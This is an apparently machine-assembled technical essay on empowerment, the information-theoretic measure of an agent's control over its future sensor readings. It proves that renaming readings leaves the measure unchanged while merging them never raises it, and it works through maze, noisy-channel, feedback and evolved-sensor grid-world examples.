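# Empowerment under relabeling and sensor coarse-graining: how far the measure depends on representation

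## What empowerment measures and what it means to rename or merge readings

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later perceive. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as a robot, an animal, a board game player or a program. An agent scores high if its different actions reliably lead to many different sensor readings, and zero if every action leads to the same reading. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summed up the behaviour the measure favours as "everything else being equal, keep your options open" when they introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005).

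To compute empowerment, someone must first list and name the agent's actions and possible sensor readings, and decide how finely to distinguish the readings. This raises the question of how much the result depends on those choices rather than on the world.

### Action, world and sensor

Empowerment models the agent and the world as a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, the action and the current state of the world together produce the next state (perhaps with some randomness), and the sensor turns that state into a reading. The reading may then influence the next action. Empowerment concerns what the agent could do rather than what it usually does, so the calculation removes this influence and treats the actions as freely chosen. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty body that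 remains.

This leaves a channel, which is a table with a row for each action a, a column for each sensor reading s, and entries p(s | a) giving the probability of that reading after that action. For a wall switch and a lamp, the row "up" has probability 1 for "lit" and 0 for "dark", and the row "down" has the reverse. The entries must describe what happens when someone sets the action, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, define the channel by intervention. Suppose a timer lights the lamp at dusk and the switch does nothing, but the owner always flips it up at dusk. A record of past behaviour would show a perfect match between switch and lamp, even though the owner has no control over the lamp.

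Mutual information is the number of bits that the reading tells, on average, about the action:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ], summed over all actions a and readings s.

Here p(a) is the probability of each action and p(s) is the overall probability of each reading. If the switch works and is up half the time, an observer learns 1 bit about it from the lamp. If the switch is up nine times in ten, the observer learns only 0.47 bits, because they could usually have guessed its position.

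Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the action:

C = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions p(a).

The switch has a capacity of 1 bit, reached when its two positions are chosen equally often, and this capacity depends only on the table. In communication engineering, capacity is the largest number of bits a sender can transmit reliably, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) also interprets it this way. Klyubin and colleagues applied the idea to an agent by treating the agent as the sender and its own later sensor as the receiver. The capacity is 0 bits if a hundred actions all produce the same reading, and 1 bit if the agent can produce either of two readings at will.

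### One step, several steps, and the starting state

One-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a single action to the next reading. Many situations differ only after several moves, so the usual form is n-step empowerment, in which the input is a whole sequence of n actions and the output is the reading at the end:

Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S), with the maximum over all distributions of action sequences and S the reading after the nth action.

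In this form the agent fixes the sequence in advance and carries it out without using new observations, so each sequence behaves like one large action and the capacity formula applies unchanged. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which the agent can react along the way, and takes the whole path through the world as the output instead of its endpoint.

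Control also varies with the state of the world. State-dependent empowerment, E(r), is the channel capacity when the world starts in state r. Ignoring the state can hide control entirely. For example, a lever might open a gate when pushed and close it when pulled, except that on half of all days the mechanism runs backwards. Averaged over days, pushing and pulling have identical effects, so the score is 0 bits, but on any given day it is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that the score ignoring the state is never higher than the average of the state-dependent scores. From here on, "empowerment" means the score for a given starting state unless stated otherwise.

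*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that are often both called empowerment: potential empowerment, the capacity just defined, and effective empowerment, the mutual information that an agent's actual policy produces. In the paper's example, a hiker on a summit has potential empowerment because many trails lead down, while effective empowerment concerns the trails the hiker actually takes. Many methods for learning skills maximise effective empowerment, so a claim proved for capacities may not apply to them without further argument.

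### Counting readings in a deterministic world

When nothing is random, the formula collapses into a count. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that is left once the action is known:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. In a deterministic world each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(S | A) = 0 and only H(S) remains to maximise. Entropy over k possible readings is at most log₂ k, and it reaches that value when all k are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this: it picks one action sequence for each reachable reading and plays each of them with probability 1/k. Hence

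E = log₂ k, where k is the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach.

Two action sequences that end in the same reading add no more empowerment than one alone. Older measures, such as "mobility" in the board game Othello, count available moves instead.

The standard illustration, from the 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, is a maze of 10 by 10 squares with walls between some of them. The agent has five actions: a move in each of the four directions, and doing nothing. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The sensor reading is the agent's position. With five moves there are 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but most lead to squares that other sequences also reach. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares to 5.52 bits in the best connected, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable squares. On an open grid without walls, the agent could reach 61 squares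 in five moves, for 5.93 bits, so the walls reduce empowerment even in the best connected squares.

| Moves | Action sequences | Empowerment in the maze (bits) | Squares within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

With one move, empowerment is lowest in dead ends, where the agent can only stay or back out. With ten moves, squares with a lower average distance to all the others tend to have higher empowerment. Once the agent has enough moves to get from any square to any other, every square has the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

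### What its inventors claimed for it

The Hertfordshire group wanted to replace utility functions that a designer must build anew for each task. Salge and colleagues describe the goal as a measure that is local, universal and task-independent. Local means that knowledge of the nearby dynamics is enough; in the maze, a square's five-step score depends only on what lies within five moves of it. Universal means that the same formula applies to any system that can be described with probabilities. The group's favourite examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a bank account, all of which they saw as stocks of options. Task-independent means that the calculation includes no goal or reward.

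Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005) that nobody has to assign a meaning to the sensor or actuator states from outside, and they call this the measure's greatest strength. No such meaning is needed because the formula contains only the probabilities of actions and readings, not what they stand for.

Insensitivity to renaming is a good property for a measure of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that AI safety needs such a measure to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and to track the power people retain as they hand over more of their affairs to AI. Both uses involve comparing systems or dates, which will seldom be described in the same way. If a score rose when an engineer renumbered the states in a log file, a rise would be no evidence that anyone had gained power, and a system under scrutiny could lower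 its score by changing the notation. Heitzig and Potham's rival measure, which starts from people's chances of attaining their goals, has a similar axiom that the names of the goals must make no difference.

Renaming sensor readings leaves empowerment unchanged, but merging them can lower it. Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (online 2016), Pattanaik and Xu showed that the only way to rank sets of options that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the options, a principle they called naive. The usual objection is that counting gives a traveller who can take a red car or a blue car as much freedom as one who can take a red car or a train. Empowerment in a deterministic world is also a count, on a logarithmic scale, but it counts readings. With a sensor that registers the vehicle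 and its colour, both travellers score 1 bit. With one that registers only the means of transport, the traveller with two cars scores zero.

### Renaming, merging and splitting the squares of the maze

Renaming replaces names one-to-one without changing the world. The maze-builder might label squares by row and column, or number them from 1 to 100 in a random order, but an agent that could reach 46 squares can still reach 46. The same holds if someone lists the actions as 1 to 5 instead of by compass direction. Rewiring, in contrast, changes the world itself. If an electrician crosses the wires so that the "north" button drives the agent south, the button has a different effect, even though the lists of buttons and squares stay the same.

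Merging, or coarse-graining, treats several distinct readings as one. Suppose the sensor reports only which two-by-two block of squares the agent is in. There are 25 blocks, and the 46 squares the best-placed agent can reach must fall into at least 12 of them, so its score drops from 5.52 bits to between 3.58 and 4.64. If the sensor reports only "left half" or "right half", no score can exceed 1 bit, and an agent that cannot cross the middle in five moves scores zero, however many squares it can reach on its own side. Merging can therefore also reverse a ranking. An agent beside the middle line that can reach both halves now scores higher than one farther away that can reach more squares but only in its own half.

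Splitting, the opposite of merging, replaces one reading with several distinguishable copies. Its effect depends on what distinguishes them. If a lamp in the maze flickers at random and the sensor reports the lamp along with the square, the number of possible readings doubles but empowerment stays the same, because the flickering is unrelated to the agent's actions. (The log-count rule no longer applies directly, since a given sequence of moves can now end in two different readings.) *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) contains a theorem that when states divide into a part the agent can influence and a part that runs by itself, only the first part matters for the capacity.

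If the sensor reports the square together with a record of every action the agent has taken, all 3,125 action sequences end in different readings, so every square in the maze, including dead ends, scores log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits. The walls no longer affect the empowerment values, although they have not moved. Salge and colleagues use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for the general problem that all places look equally good to an agent that perceives everything or can do everything.

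The mathematical question is whether the score stays the same when readings are renamed, merged or split in every channel, including noisy ones, or only in simple examples like the maze. A second question, which the theory leaves open, is who decides what the sensor reads. Klyubin and colleagues ask in their second 2005 paper whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the reading is just the visible page, but not if it also includes the feel of the hand. Their own answer was to go by what the agent perceives, but they also allowed any function of later events to replace the momentary reading. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the sensor as a matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control, so the sensor reflects the agent's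 interests as well as its equipment.

A robot experiment in *Keep Your Options Open* illustrates the size of the effect. A Sony AIBO robot dog tilted its head to a random angle 1,000 times, once every two seconds, while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. To compute a capacity, Klyubin and colleagues had to sort the angles and distances into bins, and they tried every combination from 2 to 15 bins for each. The capacity computed from this one recording ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on the numbers of bins.

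## Why renaming changes nothing and merging never adds: small channels worked through

The AIBO scores varied because each choice of bins changed which distances counted as the same reading. If the experimenters had only renumbered a given set of bins, the scores would not have changed. For any channel with finitely many actions and readings, however noisy, renaming leaves the capacity unchanged and merging readings cannot raise it.

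### Renaming rearranges the table

Take a channel p(s | a) and give every action a new name σ(a) and every reading a new name τ(s). The only requirement is that no two actions share a new name and no two readings do. The new table q then has the old entries in new places:

q(τ(s) | σ(a)) = p(s | a).

Suppose the agent chose action a with probability p(a), and now chooses σ(a) with that same probability. Each term in the sum for mutual information contains the same three numbers as before, p(a), p(s | a) and p(s), and only the order of the terms differs. So I(A; S) has its old value. Every way of choosing among the old names matches exactly one way of choosing among the new ones. The two maximisations therefore run over the same values and find the same maximum. ∎

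The argument also covers effective empowerment, provided the agent's policy carries over to the new names. If actions are continuous and limited in strength, the limits must carry over too. Because the proof only reorders rows and columns, a rewiring that swaps two rows also leaves the score unchanged, even though it changes the world.

### Merging readings can only lose information

Let T be the merged reading, computed from the original reading S by some rule such as "report only the block". The data-processing inequality states that I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S). To prove it, split the information that S and T together carry about the action in two ways:

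I(A; S, T) = I(A; S) + I(A; T | S)

I(A; S, T) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T).

The term I(A; T | S) is what T adds for someone who already knows S. This is zero, because T is computed from S. Equating the two lines gives

I(A; S) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T).

The last term is never negative, which proves the inequality. It equals the information about the action that the merge removes. The proof still works if T depends on S partly at random, as with a smudged display, as long as the randomness does not depend on the action.

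This settles the matter for one fixed way of choosing actions. Empowerment takes the best way, and the best way may change when the sensor does. So let p* be the best input for the merged sensor, and write C_T and C_S for the two capacities. With all information computed under p*,

C_T = I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S) ≤ C_S.

The first inequality is the one just proved, and the second holds because C_S is the maximum over all inputs. ∎ The proof would not work if it started from the best input for the original sensor, because it would show only that that input loses information, leaving open whether some other input gains.

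*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) uses the same steps to compare an agent's actuators with its sensors. An action changes the state of the world, and the sensor turns that state into a reading. The capacity from action to reading cannot exceed the capacity of either stage, and it can be far below both. Capdepuy's example is an agent that can see but can only act by making sounds. Its empowerment is zero, even though its actions change the world and its eyes register a great deal.

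The cost of a merge also has an upper limit. If no group contains more than m of the original readings, then someone who knows the group is unsure between at most m readings, so I(A; S | T) is at most log₂ m. Applying this to the best input for the original sensor gives

C_S − log₂ m ≤ C_T ≤ C_S.

In the maze, reporting two-by-two blocks instead of squares can therefore cost no more than 2 bits anywhere.

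The inequality applies only when one sensor is a coarser version of the other. Merging four equal bins in adjacent pairs gives two equal bins, so moving from four bins to two cannot raise a capacity computed from the same record. Three equal bins can't be merged into two equal ones, because the boundary between the two would fall inside the middle bin, so the inequality doesn't determine which of those two sensors has the higher capacity.

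A result by the statistician David Blackwell extends the loss from bits to decisions. Suppose an observer sees the reading and must make a decision, with a payoff that depends on the decision and on the agent's action. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain that processing the reading first can never raise the observer's best expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are and however often the agent takes each action. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one channel does at least as well as a second in every such problem, some processing of the first channel's output reproduces the second channel.

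### When a merge is free

A merge leaves capacity unchanged exactly when the lost term, I(A; S | T), is zero for some optimal input of the original channel. If there is such an input, the merged sensor reaches the old capacity with it. Conversely, any optimal input for the merged sensor satisfies C_T = I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S) ≤ C_S. If the two capacities are equal, both inequalities are equalities, so that input is also optimal for the original channel and its lost term is zero.

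For two merged readings s₁ and s₂, the lost term is zero when the likelihood ratio

p(s₁ | a) : p(s₂ | a)

is the same for every action a that the input uses and that can produce either reading. Someone who sees s₁ then draws the same conclusions about the action as someone who sees s₂. The flickering lamp in the maze meets this condition. For any square, "lamp on" and "lamp off" stand in the same ratio whatever the agent did, so a sensor that ignores the lamp loses nothing.

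The condition concerns only the actions that an optimal input uses. Consider an agent with three actions and three readings:

| Action | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The capacity is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by using a and b equally often and never using c. Using c would only make a and b harder to tell apart. Merging readings 1 and 2 doesn't lower the capacity because, of the two actions used, only a produces either reading. An agent that did use c would lose information from the merge, since the ratio of reading 1 to reading 2 is 1 : 1 under a and 1 : 0 under c, but the capacity would still be 1 bit.

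### A channel with blanks

In a noisy channel, how much empowerment is lost by merging readings depends on which ones are merged. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and a display. Whichever button the agent presses, the display shows the matching letter, L or R, with probability 0.8 and stays blank with probability 0.2.

When a letter appears, it identifies the button. When the display is blank, the observer knows no more than before. So if H(A) is the initial uncertainty about the button, a fifth of it remains on average:

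I(A; S) = H(A) − 0.2 H(A) = 0.8 H(A).

H(A) is at most 1 bit, when the agent uses both buttons equally, so the capacity is 0.8 bits.

| What the sensor distinguishes | Row for "left" | Row for "right" | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, blank | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800 |
| L, "R or blank" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.618 |
| "L or R", blank | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 |

In the second row of the table, R and a blank look alike on the display. A blank carries no information about the button, but R on its own proves that the agent pressed the right one, and the merge removes that certainty. If the agent uses both buttons equally, "R or blank" leaves a one in six chance that it pressed the left one. The ratio of R to blank is 0 : 0.2 for the left button and 0.8 : 0.2 for the right, so the condition for a lossless merge fails.

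Engineers call the merged version a Z-channel, and it has a known formula for its capacity:

C = log₂(1 + 0.8 × 0.2^(0.2/0.8)) = log₂ 1.535 = 0.618 bits.

To reach this value, the agent has to press the left button about 43.6 per cent of the time. If it pressed both buttons equally often, it would get only 0.610 bits. The lost term would then be 0.190 bits, the difference between 0.8 and 0.610, as the identity requires. Capacity drops by slightly less because the agent can adjust how often it presses each button.

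In the third row, the display shows only whether some letter has appeared. The two buttons now have identical rows of probabilities, so the reading gives no information about which button was pressed and the capacity is 0. Both merges reduce three readings to two, but one keeps 77 per cent of the capacity and the other keeps none, so the number of readings left does not show how much capacity was lost.

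### How merging reverses a ranking

In the maze, a sensor that reported only "left half" or "right half" could place a poorly connected square above a well connected one. The effect needs only five readings. In a deterministic world, suppose the agent can reach readings 1, 2, 3 and 4 from state X, and readings 1, 3 and 5 from state Y. X scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits and Y scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Now merge 1 with 2, and 3 with 4:

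| | Reachable readings before | Score (bits) | Reachable readings after | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 |
| Y | 1, 3, 5 | 1.585 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, 5 | 1.585 |

Neither score rose, as the theorem requires. X lost one bit because its options fell into the same groups, while Y's stayed separate and its score didn't change. An agent that moves to the state with the highest empowerment would go to X with the first sensor and to Y with the second, in the same world and with the same actions.

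A lead in empowerment of more than log₂ m bits survives every merge of readings into groups of at most m, because merging lowers the higher value by at most log₂ m bits and cannot raise the lower one. X led by only 0.415 bits, and merging in pairs can remove up to 1 bit, so its lead was not guaranteed to survive.

In a deterministic world, no merge can rank Y above X if everything reachable from Y is also reachable from X, because merging cannot then give Y a group that X lacks. The same holds if Y reaches only one reading, since Y then always scores zero. In all other cases, some sensor ranks Y above X. One such sensor keeps separate a single reading that Y can reach and X cannot, and merges all the others. Here that sensor reports only "5" or "not 5", which gives X 0 bits and Y 1 bit.

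Noisy channels also have a case where merging cannot reverse the order of two states. If every row of Y's table is a mixture of rows of X's table, an agent at X can imitate any action available at Y by choosing at random among its own. This works whatever the sensor merges, so X never scores below Y. For other pairs of states, a merge may or may not reverse the order.

### Merging actions

Actions can also be merged. Suppose a designer replaces several buttons with one that triggers one of the old actions at random, in fixed proportions. Each press now leads to an old action and then to a reading. By the data-processing inequality, the reading cannot carry more information about the new button than about the old action, so the capacity cannot rise. This result depends on taking the maximum over action probabilities, because merging actions can raise a measure that gives every action equal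 weight.

Merging actions with identical rows leaves empowerment unchanged, as with move sequences in the maze that end in the same square. *Structure and Information Parsimony* (Charvin, 2026) proves that, if every input has positive probability, the strongest compression of a channel's inputs that keeps all their information about the output merges two inputs exactly when their rows are identical, so merging any others loses information. Sensor readings can be merged without loss as long as their columns are proportional.

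Blackwell's guarantee does not extend to merged actions, however. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which merging a channel's inputs makes its output more useful for a particular decision. In a version with buttons and a lamp, button 0 leaves the lamp off, button 1 lights it with probability 2/3, and button 2 always lights it. The agent presses buttons 0 and 1 with probability 3/8 each, and button 2 with probability 1/4. An observer who sees only the lamp can bet on button 1 or button 2, and wins 1 point for a correct bet. The best strategy wins 3/8 of a point on average.

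Suppose buttons 0 and 1 each trigger one of their two old effects at random, so that each lights the lamp one time in three. The observer's best average rises to 1/2, because button 1 now usually leaves the lamp off and is easier to tell from button 2. Buttons 0 and 1 can no longer be told apart, but the observer gains nothing from distinguishing them. The capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.47 because no pair of buttons now gives perfectly distinct results. Merging actions never raises the capacity, but it can still help with a given task.

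### Merging starting states

An agent that cannot tell two starting states apart has, in effect, merged them. Its table is then the average of the tables for the two states, weighted by how likely each state is. Capdepuy uses the word "context" for whatever the agent knows before it acts, such as its last reading or a memory, and orders three scores:

context-free empowerment ≤ contextual empowerment ≤ fully state-dependent empowerment.

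The first score assumes that the agent knows nothing about the current state. The second averages the capacities for each value of the context, and the third averages the capacities for each full state of the world. The proof uses convexity. For a fixed input, the mutual information of an averaged table is at most the average of the tables' mutual informations. Choosing the best input for each table cannot lower that average.

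The lever that runs backwards on half of all days gave 0 bits when the agent didn't know which kind of day it was and 1 bit when it did. If the agent instead has a forecast of which way the lever works that is right nine times in ten, each movement has the effect the forecast predicts with probability 0.9, and the capacity of that channel is 0.53 bits.

Knowing its state does not always change an agent's empowerment. In Capdepuy's "line world", an agent can step left, step right or stay, and a wall blocks it at each end. On a line of two squares, its empowerment is 1 bit whether or not it knows where it is, because "left" always leaves it on the left square and "right" on the right. On a line of three squares, an agent at either end has an empowerment of 1 bit if it knows which end it is at, but 0.58 bits if it does not know and both ends are equally likely.

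The inequality compares the merged score with an average over states, so merging can raise the score of a particular state. Suppose a gate is locked shut on half of all days and responds to a lever on the others. The locked state scores 0 bits and the unlocked state 1 bit, for an average of 0.5. If the agent cannot tell whether the gate is locked, pushing the lever opens it half the time and pulling never does, which gives 0.32 bits. This is below the average but above the 0 bits that the locked state scores on its own.

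Someone could accidentally violate the renaming theorem's condition by naming the backwards lever's movements after their effects, so that "open" means push on normal days and pull on reversed ones. The averaged table would become perfect, and its score would rise from 0 bits to 1. The theorem doesn't cover this change because it requires the same one-to-one renaming in every state that the table averages over, and here the meaning of each name varies with the hidden state. An agent could carry out "open" only if it knew which kind of day it was or had a machine that could detect it.

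Knowing the context can help an agent choose an action that suits the state and read the result correctly. The second benefit is enough for the lever, because an agent that moves it at random but knows which way it works that day can tell from the gate which movement it made. Capdepuy proves that the total gain is at least I(A; C | S), where C is the context and the agent chooses its actions as it would without knowing C. This lower bound cannot exceed the information that the context holds about the state of the world. Capdepuy found no such ceiling for the total gain, which also includes the benefit of choosing actions to suit the state.

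The lower bound also saves computing time. In one experiment, an agent on an 8 by 8 grid could sense only whether there was a wall on each side, and a search program looked for a six-state memory that would raise its empowerment. Searching with the bound instead of the exact score cut the time per candidate from 13.0 to 1.7 milliseconds, with equally good results. Without a memory, the agent scored 0.25 bits. The best memory the exact search found raised this to 0.42 bits, mostly by keeping track of which corner the agent was in.

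### Agents that react along the way

These calculations assume that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance, but an agent that can look between moves may have more control. Suppose the agent moves the backwards lever twice on the same day, and only the gate's final position counts. Its empowerment is 0 bits if it must choose both movements beforehand. If it can watch the gate after the first movement, it learns which way the lever works and can then leave the gate open or shut at will, which gives 1 bit. Feedback helps here because the lever works the same way all day, so the channel has memory. Feedback does not increase the capacity of a channel without memory, where each use is independent of the last.

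Once actions depend on earlier readings, mutual information no longer measures control. Suppose a screen shows the result of a coin toss after each action, and the agent's second action copies the first result. The two actions and two results share 1 bit of mutual information, even though the agent has no effect on the tosses. Mutual information is symmetric, so it counts the effect of readings on actions as well as the effect of actions on readings.

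In 1990 the information theorist James Massey proposed directed information as a remedy. For n steps it is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t ; S_t | S₁, …, S_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, n.

Each term measures how much information the actions up to step t give about the reading at step t, beyond what the earlier readings give. The term leaves out later actions, so it does not count a reading's effect on them. In the coin example both terms are zero. Derpich and Østergaard (2021), in *Directed Data-Processing Inequalities for Systems with Feedback*, cite a conservation law by which mutual information is the sum of the directed flow from actions to readings and the backward flow from earlier readings to actions. In the coin example, the whole bit is backward flow. Without feedback, the backward flow is zero, so mutual information equals the directed flow from actions to readings.

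The plain form of the data-processing inequality can also fail when there is feedback. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues encounter this problem when they trace how events reveal a person's goal. The course of events can reveal more about the goal than the person's actions do, even though the goal affects the world only through those actions. For example, suppose a player has secret instructions, equally likely to be "match the coin" or "oppose the coin", and a screen shows first the coin and then the player's move. The moves alone look random and reveal 0 bits about the instructions, but the full record reveals them completely.

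The plain inequality fails because the player's move depends on both the instructions and the coin. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a directed version, in which the information events provide about the goal cannot exceed the directed information from actions to events. In the game, both quantities are 1 bit.

Merging readings never increases empowerment, even when the agent reacts to them. We can replace the agent's policy with a plan, drawn at random before the start, that lists an action for every possible history of readings. Given the readings so far, the plan fixes the actions so far, and it affects the world only through those actions. The directed information from actions to readings therefore equals the ordinary mutual information between the plan and the full sequence of readings. Because the plan does not depend on the readings, the ordinary data-processing inequality applies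 to it. Coarser readings also leave the agent with fewer plans, since it cannot react to differences it does not see.

Derpich and Østergaard prove a more general result for loops in which signals pass through several stages, each with its own outside disturbance. If the disturbances satisfy certain independence conditions and one pair of signals lies inside another pair along the loop, the directed information between the inner pair is at least as large as that between the outer pair.

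### Exact and approximate symmetries

Every renaming preserves the capacity, but only some renamings leave the table unchanged. In the channel with blanks, swapping the two buttons and also swapping the letters L and R does so. This symmetry explains why equal use of the buttons is optimal. If an input is optimal, swapping its two button probabilities gives another optimal input. The average of the two is equal use, and it is also optimal because mutual information is a concave function of the input probabilities. Merging R with the blank breaks the symmetry, and the best input then moves away from equal use.

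Charvin distinguishes two kinds of symmetry. An invariance renames only the inputs and leaves the table unchanged, so it can only swap inputs whose rows are identical. An equivariance renames inputs and outputs together, as in swapping the buttons and the letters at the same time.

The thesis connects both invariances and equivariances to compression. For invariances it uses the information bottleneck, an established method that compresses one variable while keeping a chosen amount of its information about another. A renaming of the inputs is an invariance exactly when it leaves the result of the best lossless compression unchanged. Equivariances need a new method, which compresses input-output pairs jointly. When no information may be lost, this method merges two pairs exactly when their entries in the table are equal.

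If we allow some loss, we can define an approximate symmetry as a change that does not affect the output of a lossy compression. Real tables will often have only symmetries of this kind. Suppose an agent has two actions, one giving reading 1 with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.52, and both giving reading 2 otherwise. The two rows differ, so merging the actions loses the channel's entire capacity, but that is only about 0.0003 bits.

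Charvin tested the definition on a 5-by-5 grid, with a table giving the probability of each of four directions at each position. The original table had many exact symmetries. One random disturbance broke all of them except the quarter turns, and a second, smaller one broke those too. As the compression became stronger, the quarter turns reappeared first and the more heavily disturbed symmetries later.

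The method is limited as a way to find symmetries in an agent's table. It produces a compression, and Charvin has no general way yet to recover the renamings from it. For equivariances, the compression can also merge pairs that no symmetry connects, since two entries may be equal by coincidence. The theorems on equivariances cover only finite tables without zero entries, which excludes deterministic worlds such as the maze.

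## Grid worlds: a box the agent cannot see and sensors chosen by evolution

Merging readings can lower empowerment more in one state than in another, which reversed a ranking in the five-reading example. It can also erase a ranking. Klyubin and colleagues gave an example in their first paper on empowerment, which compared four versions of a grid world with one box.

The grid has no edges. The agent has the same five actions as in the maze, and its score is its five-step empowerment. In two versions the box is fixed, and an agent that tries to move into it stays where it is. In the other two, the agent pushes the box one square ahead by moving into it. The sensor always gives the agent's position, and in one version of each pair it also gives the box's position.

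### Four maps of the same grid

Without a box, an agent with n moves can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which are its own square and 4k more at each distance k from 1 to n. For five moves this gives the 61 squares and 5.93 bits of the open grid mentioned earlier, and every square has this score because all have the same surroundings. With the box, the scores in bits are:

| What the sensor gives | Fixed box | Pushable box |
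|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Agent's and box's positions | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

An agent right beside a fixed box can reach only 58 squares, which gives 5.86 bits. It cannot enter the box's square, and it cannot reach the two farthest squares directly behind the box because walking round takes two extra moves. Klyubin and colleagues also scored an agent that starts on the box's square. That agent can reach all 61 squares, so the map has a high point in the middle of the low ones. Seeing the box makes no difference, because its position never changes and a sensor that leaves it out merges no outcomes.

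A pushable box never blocks the agent, so the agent can reach the same 61 squares as on an empty grid. If the sensor gives only the agent's position, every square scores 5.93 bits. If it also gives the box's position, the score depends on the number of combinations of final positions. Two routes to the same square then count separately if they leave the box in different places. An agent that starts beside the box can produce 179 combinations, for 7.48 bits. The maximum is 7.79 bits (221 combinations), on the box's own square, where the agent can step off in any direction and then push the box the opposite way. An agent more than five squares away cannot reach the box in time, so it scores 5.93 bits with either sensor.

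The agent moves the box in the same way whether or not it can see it. Salge and colleagues point out that seeing the box only lets the agent distinguish states of the world that it could already produce. Hiding the box therefore merges all readings that have the agent on the same square, and by the data-processing inequality this cannot raise any score. The score falls by 1.86 bits on the box's square, by 1.55 bits beside it and by nothing far away. These drops equal the amounts by which each square had outscored distant squares, so all squares now score the same. An agent that seeks higher empowerment would walk towards the box if it could see it, but would otherwise have no reason to prefer any direction.

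Klyubin and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between a fixed and a pushable box when the agent can see it. Making the box pushable moves the squares around it from the lowest scores on the map to among the highest, although the formula and the sensor stay the same and nobody has told the agent that movable objects are interesting. This is good evidence that empowerment responds to changes in the world, but the response depends on the sensor. An agent that cannot see the box could still discover a fixed one, because some of its moves would fail, but a pushable box has no effect on its channel.

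### Letting a search choose the sensor

If the choice of sensor matters this much, one option is to search for the sensor that gives the agent the highest empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tried this in two experiments, published in 2005 and 2008, using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, makes altered copies of the best ones and repeats.

The agent moves on an infinite grid with a source at the centre. The source emits a signal of strength 1/d² at distance d, and 2 at the source. At each step the agent stays put or moves one square. Its sensor consists of detectors at fixed positions relative to its body. The reading is the name of the detector that measures the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. Because the signal weakens with distance, that detector is always the one nearest the source. Any other signal that weakened with distance would produce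 the same readings.

Each layout could have up to 20 detectors, placed anywhere in a 21-by-21 square centred on the agent. Klyubin and colleagues describe a search that began with five random layouts. In each generation, each of the five layouts produced five offspring with detectors added or deleted, and the best five of the parents and offspring survived. They ran the search at least ten times for each starting square, with 1,000 generations per run. A layout's fitness was its four-step empowerment minus 0.001 bits for every detector.

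Apart from the random ties, the reading depends only on where the agent ends up, so each layout is a coarse version of a sensor that gives the agent's position. The agent can reach 41 squares in four moves, so a sensor that distinguished them all would score log₂ 41, or 5.36 bits. With 20 detectors the score cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

In the 2005 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for six starting squares. They also ran the reverse search, in which they fixed a sensor with 16 possible readings and used the algorithm to select up to ten actions. Each action was a jump of at most four squares horizontally and four vertically.

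| Start (squares from the source, in two directions) | Evolved sensor, fixed actions (bits) | Evolved actions, fixed sensor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| 10, 0 | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| 10, 10 | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| 20, 0 | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| 20, 10 | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| 20, 20 | 2.807 | 2.807 |

The search found two kinds of sensor. Near the source, the best detectors form a two-dimensional cluster that covers the source's position relative to the agent. When the agent moves, a different detector becomes the nearest to the source, so the reading roughly gives the source's distance and direction. Farther away, the detectors form an arc centred on the source, so they are all about equally far from it. A sideways step changes which detector is nearest, but a step towards or away from the source has little effect, so the reading gives only the source's direction.

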